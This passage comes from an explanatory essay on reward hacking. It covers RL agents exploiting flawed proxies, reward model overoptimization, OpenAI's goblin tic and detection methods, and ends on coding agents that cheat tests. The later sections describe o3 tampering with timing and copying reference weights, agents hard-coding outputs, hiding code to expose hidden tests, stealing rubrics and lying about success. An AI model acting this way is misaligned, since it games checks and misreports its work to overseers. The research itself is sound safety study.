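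In the simulation, smaller networks learned to merge while slowing the highway traffic slightly, and larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Pan and colleagues don't explain why size made the difference. The small networks could probably represent the exploit, because "always brake" is about the simplest policy possible. Even the network they later used as an example of acceptable behaviour on this task, which had a single hidden layer of four units, was large enough to represent it. Size may instead have affected which policies training could reach. A car that hesitates and then merges slowly probably scores worse than one that merges smoothly or one that never merges, so an agent that had learned to merge would have to pass through lower-scoring policies before it learned to stop. Larger networks may do this more easily, but nobody tested it.

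### Four proxies that did no harm

Under the other four proxies, true reward did not fall as networks grew. Three of these were misweightings, which can be harmless. Suppose the true reward penalizes a driver's delay and acceleration equally, while the proxy gives acceleration only a tenth of that weight. A more skilful driver who cuts delay by 10 and acceleration by 2 improves the true reward by 12 and the proxy by 10.2. A driver who cuts delay by 10 but accelerates 20 more improves the proxy by 8 and worsens the true reward by 10. Whether the proxy causes harm therefore depends on whether the environment allows the second driver's trade-off and whether the agent can reach it.

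The fourth harmless proxy, in Riverraid, rewarded the plane for surviving and penalised it for shooting. It looks the most dangerous of the harmless proxies because Pan and colleagues used the game's own score as the true reward, and the game awards points for destroying enemies. Larger networks did shoot less, but their true reward went up because they flew better and survived longer, and the game also gives points for passing checkpoints.

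"Harmless" here describes only the trend across network sizes, and some agents still found exploits. Some of those that were supposed to avoid shooting earned a high proxy score through a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game went on. The misweighted Riverraid proxy is also the one under which longer training eventually lowered the true reward. Pan and colleagues later collected policies to test detectors on a misweighted merge task, apparently the one with the acceleration penalty, and one of the researchers judged seven of its ten policies problematic.

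A reviewer could have tried to predict the harmful proxies from the type of flaw, by accepting proxies that only get the weights wrong and distrusting those with any other flaw. This rule would have flagged five of the nine proxies, four of them harmful, and missed one harmful proxy with a lane-change penalty, so its coverage and precision are both 80%. But nobody wrote the rule down before the experiment, and nine cases are very few. If the type of flaw made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the rule would occur by chance one time in six.

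The correlation between proxy and true reward also helped somewhat in predicting reward hacking. Pan and colleagues took agents from the first 1% of training and from the point of highest proxy reward, ran each 30 times, and calculated the correlation between the two rewards. Highly correlated pairs showed no reward hacking, and the one negatively correlated pair, average speed on the merge, showed the most. Agents also hacked proxies whose correlation with the true reward was lower but still clearly positive. A reviewer could check the correlation early, with little training, but a moderately positive result would be weak evidence about whether agents will hack the proxy.

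### Sudden shifts and anomaly detectors

Extrapolating from smaller models, a common way to forecast a large model's behaviour, would have failed on the highway task. The agents with smaller networks all merged, so their results contained no information about how well stopping would score or when agents with larger networks would start doing it. The switch to stopping was abrupt because an agent that maximizes a score gains nothing by mixing two strategies once one scores higher. The glucose agents showed no such jump, so extrapolating from the smaller networks could have given some warning.

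Pan and colleagues proposed a defence that compares each new policy with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized network whose behaviour humans had approved. Their detectors ran the new policy, recorded the situations it encountered, and measured how differently the two policies would act in them. They tested the detectors on 74 policies from the traffic and COVID tasks, 38 of them problematic. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%.

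The best detector for each task scored between 71% and 89%, but every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. In the COVID task, the average difference from the trusted policy scored 45% under one distance measure, no better than guessing, while the range between the largest and smallest differences scored 88% under another. Someone who didn't already know which policies were bad would have had no way to choose between these detectors. The method also detects any difference from the trusted policy, whether or not it is harmful, so it can flag a policy that is simply better. It needs a trained policy to examine, so it can't be used to review a design before training.

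### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gives an earlier example of long training with unexpected results. The OpenAI researchers trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward, and neither team was rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

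After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After 75 million more, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders began to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena. The researchers thought this would be the last stage, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, nothing up to that point had surprised them. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride the box across the arena to the shelter. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes first.

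This "box surfing" was possible because the movement action pushed an agent along whether or not the agent was touching the ground. If the agent held the box beneath it, the box moved too. To foresee this, a reviewer would have had to know how the simulator applied forces and think of combining that with the grab action. The designers had written the environment themselves, but OpenAI admitted that they hadn't known it supported some of the strategies. Whether surfing is an exploit depends on the intended task. A surfing seeker does find the hiders, so the score is accurate. But it relies on impossible physics, and Baker and colleagues list surfing among the "unwanted behaviors" they would like to prevent.

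A reviewer who examined the agents after 110 million games would have seen four sensible strategies and no surfing. Batch size, another aspect of search strength, also affected how far the agents progressed. The team normally updated the network from batches of 64,000 short chunks of play. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, the agents did not learn to lock away the ramps in the training time allowed. The team didn't rerun the later stages at different scales, so its evidence about surfing comes from training time alone.

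### Language models trained in flawed environments

These results are old, and the networks were tiny by current standards. The hide-and-seek policy had 1.6 million parameters, while the language models in recent experiments have billions and were trained on a great deal of text about programming, games and cheating before reinforcement learning began.

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, researchers from IBM and the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab presented four "vulnerability games", training tasks with planted loopholes. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that when models graded their own answers and audits were rare, they learned to claim that every answer was correct. When the score for a summary counted overlapping words, they wrote summaries that scored well but were less useful. In a coding task,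 they edited a score field instead of solving the problem. They also learned to behave safely only when a prompt's style resembled a test. The models found some of these exploits by chance and training then amplified them, while other exploits earned reward from the start.

The article reports that exploits became more frequent as models became more capable, which agrees with Pan and colleagues, but it gives no figures. It also reports that genuine performance often improved at the same time, so the share of exploits among successes could have risen or fallen, as in the toy model.

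In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017. Some of the puzzles have an observed reward, which trains the agent, and a hidden reward for what the designers want. Before training, the models did badly on both rewards and showed no gap between them, so training produced the gap that appeared afterwards.

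One puzzle is a miniature boat race that rewards the agent for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The 7 and 14 billion parameter models learned to step on and off a single arrow, and received an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the puzzle. It received a hidden reward of 48 and an observed reward of 24, so racing as intended scored slightly higher even on the observed reward. The smaller models got stuck on a suboptimal exploit, which *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* warned could happen in gradual training. Çağatan and Zhao also blame a lack of exploration, since a model that never tries a lap can't be rewarded for one. Stronger search might have helped the smaller models escape the exploit here, although it led the agent to the exploit on Pan and colleagues' highway.

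In another puzzle, the hidden reward, which reflects what the designers want, always penalises a short cut, but the observed reward penalises it only when a supervisor is present. The hidden reward was near zero for the smallest models, about 10 in the two successful runs out of three at 7 billion parameters, and about 25 at 14 billion. The observed reward rose from about 25 to 40 between the two larger sizes. The paper reports that the gap between the rewards narrowed at 14 billion, but on these rounded figures it was about 15 at both sizes. The larger model seems to have taken the unsupervised short cut about as often and improved in other ways. The hidden reward therefore rose with model size, unlike in Pan and colleagues' five harmful cases, although the exploit remained. The 14 billion run ended before training had settled.

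Çağatan and Zhao tried to remove the exploits by giving credit for individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its past moves and rewarding randomness in its outputs, but none of these worked. In their tests of untrained models, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an excellent hidden reward in a puzzle about accepting shutdown, but this was a false success because it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

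The nonprofit research group EleutherAI had trouble producing reward hacking. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of planted exploit, ranging from writing a particular string in a comment to altering the inputs from which the verifier calculates the correct answers. Hints in the problem descriptions made it possible to deduce each exploit, but Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the verifiers very slowly or not at all unless prompted to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that had bugs but passed weak tests.

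A follow-up experiment measured models' ability to find exploits separately from their propensity to use them. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models to imitate examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen, the larger model, did so in under 5%. Pan and colleagues' agents had no comparable propensity to measure, because everything they did came from training on the proxy.

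What a model has learned before reinforcement learning may matter more than its size. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the program that checks the answer, and let them edit both. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The team also ran the same reinforcement learning on models first fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions, about 1.2% of which happened to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then cheated in 96% of its final answers, while the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated. Some models gave up correct solutions that they had been producing.

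The newer experiments mostly support the 2022 result on training time, since more training on a flawed reward tends to reinforce an exploit once the model has begun to use it. The evidence on model size is weaker. *Countdown-Code* found no consistent trend. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters against a weak AI grader and reports that larger models did better by a stricter standard, while undeserved credit grew at a similar rate at every size.

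### Forecasting exploits from smaller runs

Sudden changes also occur within a single training run. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two models learning to solve programming problems tried to cheat and failed for about the first 10 steps, went back to honest attempts until about step 25, and then began cheating successfully. Anyone extrapolating from step 20 would have concluded that the problem had gone away. The pattern appeared in both models with all five random seeds.

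However, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) shows that some of these shifts are predictable. The researchers told models that a function named run_tests() would check their programs, but didn't show them the function. A model could therefore cheat by writing its own version that approved anything. The researchers recorded how cheating spread in ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and fitted a simple simulator to those runs. For each problem, the simulator tracks the chances that an attempt will be correct, cheating or something else, and how success on one problem changes these chances on the others.

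They then used the simulator to predict when cheating would make up half of all attempts by a model with 4 billion parameters, under eight training plans that differed in features such as the order of problems. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Using five real training runs to predict the next five gave an error of 23.5%, because the timing varied so much between runs. One of the eight plans had an error of exactly zero, probably because cheating never reached half of attempts within the allotted steps. Without that plan, the simulator's average error is about 13%.

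The researchers also used the simulator to help choose problem orders that roughly doubled the time before cheating took over. Starting with easy problems tended to make cheating take over sooner, perhaps because it left the hard problems together at the end, when honest solutions were too rare to compete. More attempts per problem also made it happen sooner, as expected from the toy model's arithmetic.

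This success is consistent with Pan and colleagues' warning about extrapolation, because Deng and colleagues already knew the loophole. They had a program that recognised the exploit, and before training they sampled the larger model 1,024 times on each problem to measure how often it already cheated. Their simulator has no category for an exploit that nobody has thought of. Rare exploits are difficult to forecast even when researchers know what to look for. In a later experiment, EleutherAI steered a model towards known exploits and corrected for the steering to estimate how often it would use them unprompted. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

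Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied verifiers that are language models. For each of 14 known exploits, they multiplied how often a model produced it before training by how often the verifier accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where an exploit took hold, the exploit with the highest product took hold first.

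## Language models optimized against a learned reward model

The designers in the earlier cases wrote their proxies by hand. For many language tasks, such as giving a helpful answer, nobody knows how to write a suitable formula, so developers train a proxy instead. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and train a neural network to predict those choices. This network, called a reward model, gives every answer a score, and people should tend to prefer answers with higher scores. A reviewer could have found the stationary-car problem by reading the speed formula, but nobody can read a reward model's scoring rule that way, because it consists of millions or billions of weights.

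Developers optimize against a reward model mainly through best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights, while best-of-n selection, which the toy model also uses, leaves them unchanged.

### A large model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people, because measuring how answers change as search increases would take a huge number of human judgments. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the results. They then optimized language models against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores. Both scores rose at first, but with enough optimization the gold score fell while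 the proxy score kept rising.

To put the two search methods on one scale, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model. For each answer that the optimized model gives, take the logarithm of its probability under the optimized model divided by its probability under the starting model. The average of these logarithms is the KL divergence. A model that always gives an answer its starting version gave one time in a thousand has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9, using natural logarithms. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the average gold score, set to zero for the starting model. The fitted curves are

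best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d).

Roughly, a describes how fast search improves the answers, and b describes how fast further search erodes the gain. Both depend on the reward model, and the values for one method don't apply to the other. The reinforcement learning curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, so it is probably inaccurate for very small amounts of training.

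For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

A single answer is equally likely to fall at any percentile u of the proxy's scores, but the best of n answers falls there with density n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over these best answers gives the formula.

If a = 1 and b = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 and an n of about 1,400.

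| Answers drawn (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

After the peak, more search slowly makes the answers worse. In this example, drawing 60,000 answers gives a slightly worse result than drawing 100, and the gold score would not fall back to zero until n reached about 200 billion. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the starting model. Reinforcement learning moves much further from it. Gao and colleagues found that its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and that both the improvement in answers and their decline took more KL divergence than with best-of-n.

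Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mostly because of answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. If the proxy were instead the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, some of the search would be wasted on answers that scored well by luck, but the gold score would still rise with the proxy.

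*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* contains a real forecast, because the form of its best-of-n curve was chosen from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested up to n = 60,000. This forecast differs from a design review because the curve predicts how much search will raise or lower quality, but doesn't identify which flaw in the reward model will be responsible.

### More search or a larger searcher

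Drawing more answers or training for longer increases the amount of search, while adding parameters makes the model doing the search larger. Pan and colleagues mostly varied the size of the network. For their main curves, Gao and colleagues varied the amount of search and kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues also optimized a larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, against the same proxy. It started with better answers and gained less from optimization. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. So the larger policy did not over-optimize more, although the researchers had expected it to. They suggest that a larger policy may just be better at imitating the human-written examples it first learned from. They tried only two policy sizes, though they got similar results with a much larger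 proxy.

The size of the reward model mattered more. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score reached a higher peak, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak for other sizes. More comparisons also helped once there were about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not help.

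Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't produce better answers at any given KL divergence from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

All of these results treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so an answer that the gold model scores highly counts as good even if people would not like it.

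### Later tests of the curves

More recent experiments confirm that the gold score can rise and then fall, though it doesn't always. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, observed this in some best-of-n experiments with small proxies, while other proxies conflicted with the gold model from the start. They also state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses direction exactly once.

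The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose an answer's true quality is 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 80th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The average true quality of the best-of-n winner is 0.30 at n = 1, 0.39 at n = 2, 0.03 at n = 20 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. A designer who doesn't know whether this condition is met can't assume the first peak is the best one.

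Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model, they prove that the possible improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed. Search beyond about log M gains nothing, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide it. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the peak gold scores closely, though for the smallest proxy plain log M fitted about as well. If improvement were exactly proportional to that square root, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would increase it by only 41%. More data therefore allows more search,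 but at a very poor rate of exchange.

The finding on policy size has received more mixed support. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to solve arithmetic word problems, with another language model judging each solution without seeing the correct answer. The judges accepted more and more solutions, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's solutions rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Many of the incorrect solutions that judges accepted were fluent but contained an error, such as one wrong sum.

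Judges that were more accurate before training were usually exploited less. The larger policy exploited the 3-billion-parameter judge less than the smaller policy did, and the two exploited a 7-billion-parameter judge about equally. This agrees with Gao and colleagues that a larger policy does not necessarily hack more. However, both policies are tiny, and twelve combinations of policy and judge were too few to separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of its advantage over the policy.

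Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), however, found a case in which larger policies overoptimized sooner, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies to write stories, using 4-billion-parameter judges to choose the better of two drafts and a 32-billion-parameter gold model to score the results. With a judge that reasoned before choosing, the gold score peaked at about step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy, about step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy, and around step 460, near the end of training, for smaller policies. With a judge that answered immediately, larger policies did better. The early peak doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal KL divergence rather than equal numbers of steps, but it suggests that a developer who trains a larger policy for the usual number of steps may train past the peak.

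The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, yet the policies trained with them had lower peak gold scores in seven of eight comparisons. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers one possible explanation. Its experiments found that a more accurate reward model can do worse within a fixed training budget if it gives similar scores to most answers, because the policy then learns slowly. In a design review, accuracy on a test set is therefore weak evidence of how well a reward model will work when a policy is optimized against it. In the story experiment, the policies may also have exploited flaws in the gold model. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the policy's best checkpoint began with the same line, and when Raychev and colleagues had a different model judge a sample of stories, it showed no clear preference between the two kinds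 of training.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example from production models. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI noticed in November 2025, after a safety researcher asked to include the words in a check of verbal tics, but the level didn't seem alarming. Mentions increased again with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced them to "Nerdy", a personality users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

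OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful, nerdy answers. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, says the reward came from a reward model, though OpenAI calls it only a reward signal. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the Nerdy reward tended to favour the answers with these words. The reward was meant to encourage playfulness, and mentioning a goblin was an easy way to score well.

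The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, where it grew by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the reward made creatures more common in the model's outputs, and that later training on some of those outputs reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI instructed it not to mention creatures in Codex. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice and also covered raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

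A reviewer could reasonably have expected some kind of verbal tic, because the Nerdy prompt asked for "playful use of language". But that prediction is about as vague as "the camera might be fooled", and hardly anyone would have guessed that the tic would involve goblins. A checklist of known flaws wouldn't have helped much either. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models and found that familiar biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence persisted. A reviewer who checked for all three could still have approved the Nerdy reward.

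Reviewers would have had a better chance of finding the goblin preference by searching for unusual preferences than by guessing them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes a test that gives a reward model every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as a one-word answer and ranks them by score. This test might have ranked "goblin" suspiciously high, or it might have missed the preference, since a reward model can score goblins highly in a metaphor but not as a whole answer. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes explanations for why a reward model scores one answer above another and tests them on altered answers. It identified six candidate flaws in one reward model from 50 pairs of answers.

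OpenAI could have run a similar comparison on samples from the model before training, because the comparison needed only answers and their scores. But an exploit may be very rare at that stage. When Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 answers from an untrained policy for their 14 known exploits, they found 19 examples in total, and they had to plant more before any exploit took hold. A reviewer could get round this by inserting words into ordinary answers and scoring them again, but would need to try many words. To predict that the habit would spread beyond Nerdy, a reviewer would have needed to know that later training reused the model's outputs.

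OpenAI didn't publish a list of predictions made before training, so nobody can calculate what share of the problems its reviewers foresaw. The episode is also poor evidence on whether stronger optimizers find more loopholes. Newer models mentioned goblins more often, but they differed from older models in training data as well as capability, and some of that data already contained goblins.

### An attacker and an auditor

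A developer can train a model to find out which answers a reward model scores highly, instead of guessing. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with two opposing models, a Hacker and an Auditor, and a reward model with fixed weights. The Hacker is a language model that learns to write answers that earn high reward. The Auditor is a small network that estimates the probability that an answer is genuine, using the reward model's internal activations, the numbers the reward model calculates just before producing a score. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor gives its answer a low probability of being genuine, so it has to find exploits that look genuine, and the Auditor keeps learning from the ones it misses.

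Beigi and colleagues then froze the Auditor and trained a new policy as usual, except that they multiplied each reward by a power of the Auditor's estimate that the answer was genuine. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 10 and the Auditor gives it a 20% chance of being genuine. With a power of 2, the policy receives 10 × 0.2², or 0.4.

The experiments covered agreeing with users who are wrong, writing overlong answers, and cheating to pass visible code tests. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, were typical.

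| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly agrees with user | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheats on code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The Auditor barely reduced useful performance. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered helpfulness from 79.2 to 78.6 and raised the share of programs that passed hidden tests from 37.1% to 38.4%. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers also helped, which suggests that the Hacker had found real flaws, but the Auditor helped more.

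The team also compared the Auditor with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that read only the text of each answer, much as a human reviewer would. Among answers that the reward model scored highly, GPT-4 gave genuine ones an average score of 0.78 and exploits 0.34, while the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. This comparison may overstate the Auditor's advantage, because the genuine answers came from the same pool of preferred answers that supplied its training examples.

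The attack happens before the main training, so it counts as a design review, but it produces a filter rather than a list of loopholes that someone could check or repair. The filter also works best on the kinds of exploit the Auditor was trained on. An Auditor trained on flattery was fairly good at recognising overlong answers, and vice versa, but when one of the two domains was code, detection scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, where guessing scores 0.5. The Hackers transferred more easily between domains. After one was trained only to cheat on code, its rate of wrongly agreeing with users rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, even though it was never rewarded for this.

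Beigi and colleagues argue that ordinary training puts less pressure on the Auditor than a Hacker trying to evade it does. That is plausible for a policy of the same size trained for a similar time, but they didn't test a frozen Auditor against a much larger policy or a much longer search. Even in their experiment, the policy cheated on the code tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

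## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands, edits code and looks at the results, repeating these steps until it submits its work. The proxy is usually a test suite, which runs the submitted program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. A reviewer can read a test suite line by line, which nobody can do with a reward model. In many set-ups the agent can also read the tests, because they are in the same folders as the code, and sometimes it can edit them.

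Agents mostly pass the tests without doing the task in three ways. First, they may change the tests or the scoring code. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that OpenAI's o3 model, which had to write a fast calculation for a graphics chip, eventually tampered with the time measurements so that it could record any duration. Second, they may hard-code the expected outputs, so that the program recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. Third, they may retrieve an existing answer from the internet, the project's version history, or a file that the evaluators left within reach.

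*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports some more inventive exploits. Some programs returned a special object instead of a number, written to count as equal to anything it was compared with. Others counted how often the tests had called them and changed their answer accordingly. A reviewer can safely predict that an agent might hard-code answers to any finite set of visible tests, but this prediction applies to nearly every test suite, so it gives little information about a particular one.

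### A training script that skipped the training

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found one of the clearest cases in RE-Bench, its collection of machine learning research problems. One task supplies a script that fine-tunes a language model, and the agent has to make the script faster without changing the result. A scoring program times the new script, compares its trained weights with a reference set, and rejects the submission if the total difference reaches 5.3. The designers had apparently thought of scripts that finish early because they train badly, but the comparison doesn't stop a script that copies the reference weights, which takes almost no time and gives a difference of zero.

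METR had seen this exploit in a weaker model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which failed a few times to speed up the script, then copied the reference weights and added random noise to simulate training. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that the stronger o3 cheated on this task almost every time METR tested it. The o1-preview account describes a single run, so the two models' cheating rates can't be compared. But both models found the loophole, so the ability to find it can't fully explain why o3 used it so consistently.

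The rate varied widely by task. Before o3's release, METR had found attempts at reward hacking in only 1% to 2% of the model's runs across RE-Bench and HCAST, a set of more general tasks. Even when the average is that low, a model can cheat in nearly every run of a particular task.

In June 2025 METR also reported the results of changing the prompt. Rogero reproduces them in his September 2026 review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

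| Prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| Asked to keep to approaches the designer had in mind | 95% |
| Asked not to cheat | 80% |
| Asked not to reward hack | 70% |
| Told that the script would help Alzheimer's researchers, and asked to take no shortcuts | 70% |

The figures are all consistent with 20 runs per prompt, which would make the difference between 70% and 80% only two runs. None of the requests clearly helped.

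*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* independently reran the task with o3 and found the same behaviour in all 10 runs. Adding a sentence that forbade copying the reference model made no difference, and neither did much longer and clearer instructions. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the rate to 3 in 10, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Rewriting the task as a casual request from a colleague brought the cheating back. A language model judged all these runs, and its judgments were checked on only a few examples, but the exploit is easy to recognise.

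METR's findings on later models are worse. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes the finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", often in elaborate ways that METR believes humans would not consider. If METR is right, a reviewer who looks for loopholes by imagining how a person would cheat will miss some of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, and Rogero describes it trying various ways to steal the grading rubric.

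In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal tests it wasn't supposed to see. METR did not consider the resulting scores a robust measure of the model's abilities. But METR's 2026 risk report is a poor source for comparing developers, because METR writes that it tried not to invite such comparisons.

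### Tasks with no honest solution

Zhong and colleagues built a benchmark of tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. They took short, self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench and bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench, then had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written instructions. If a function should return 4 for some input, the altered test might require 5, or the suite might require both 4 and 5. The researchers told agents in the prompt to prioritize the instructions over the tests, and to stop and report any conflict. In the pass-or-fail toy model, h is zero, so the pass rate measures e directly.

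GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered expectation and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench problems with one altered expectation, it passed only 2.9%. More capable models generally cheated more on SWE-bench, but Anthropic's newer Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

The team also let agents search more by allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests. This raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the contradictory version from 33% to 38%.

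This benchmark gives the same score to a model that tries to cheat and fails as to one that refuses, so its scores combine ability to cheat with willingness to cheat. It also doesn't show whether a model would cheat when it could pass honestly. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that models exploit the scoring on difficult but realistic optimisation tasks. The behaviour is milder in ordinary use, but it still occurs. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which looked for agents that lied about their success or weakened monitoring and review. Transluce found severe cases in nearly 2% of the sessions.

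### Passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones

Zhao and colleagues got the opposite result on capability with SpecBench. It has 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent works against visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test does both at once. The benchmark's measure of reward hacking is

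gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Every model scored close to full marks on the visible tests. The gap was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but even the highest-scoring model had one.

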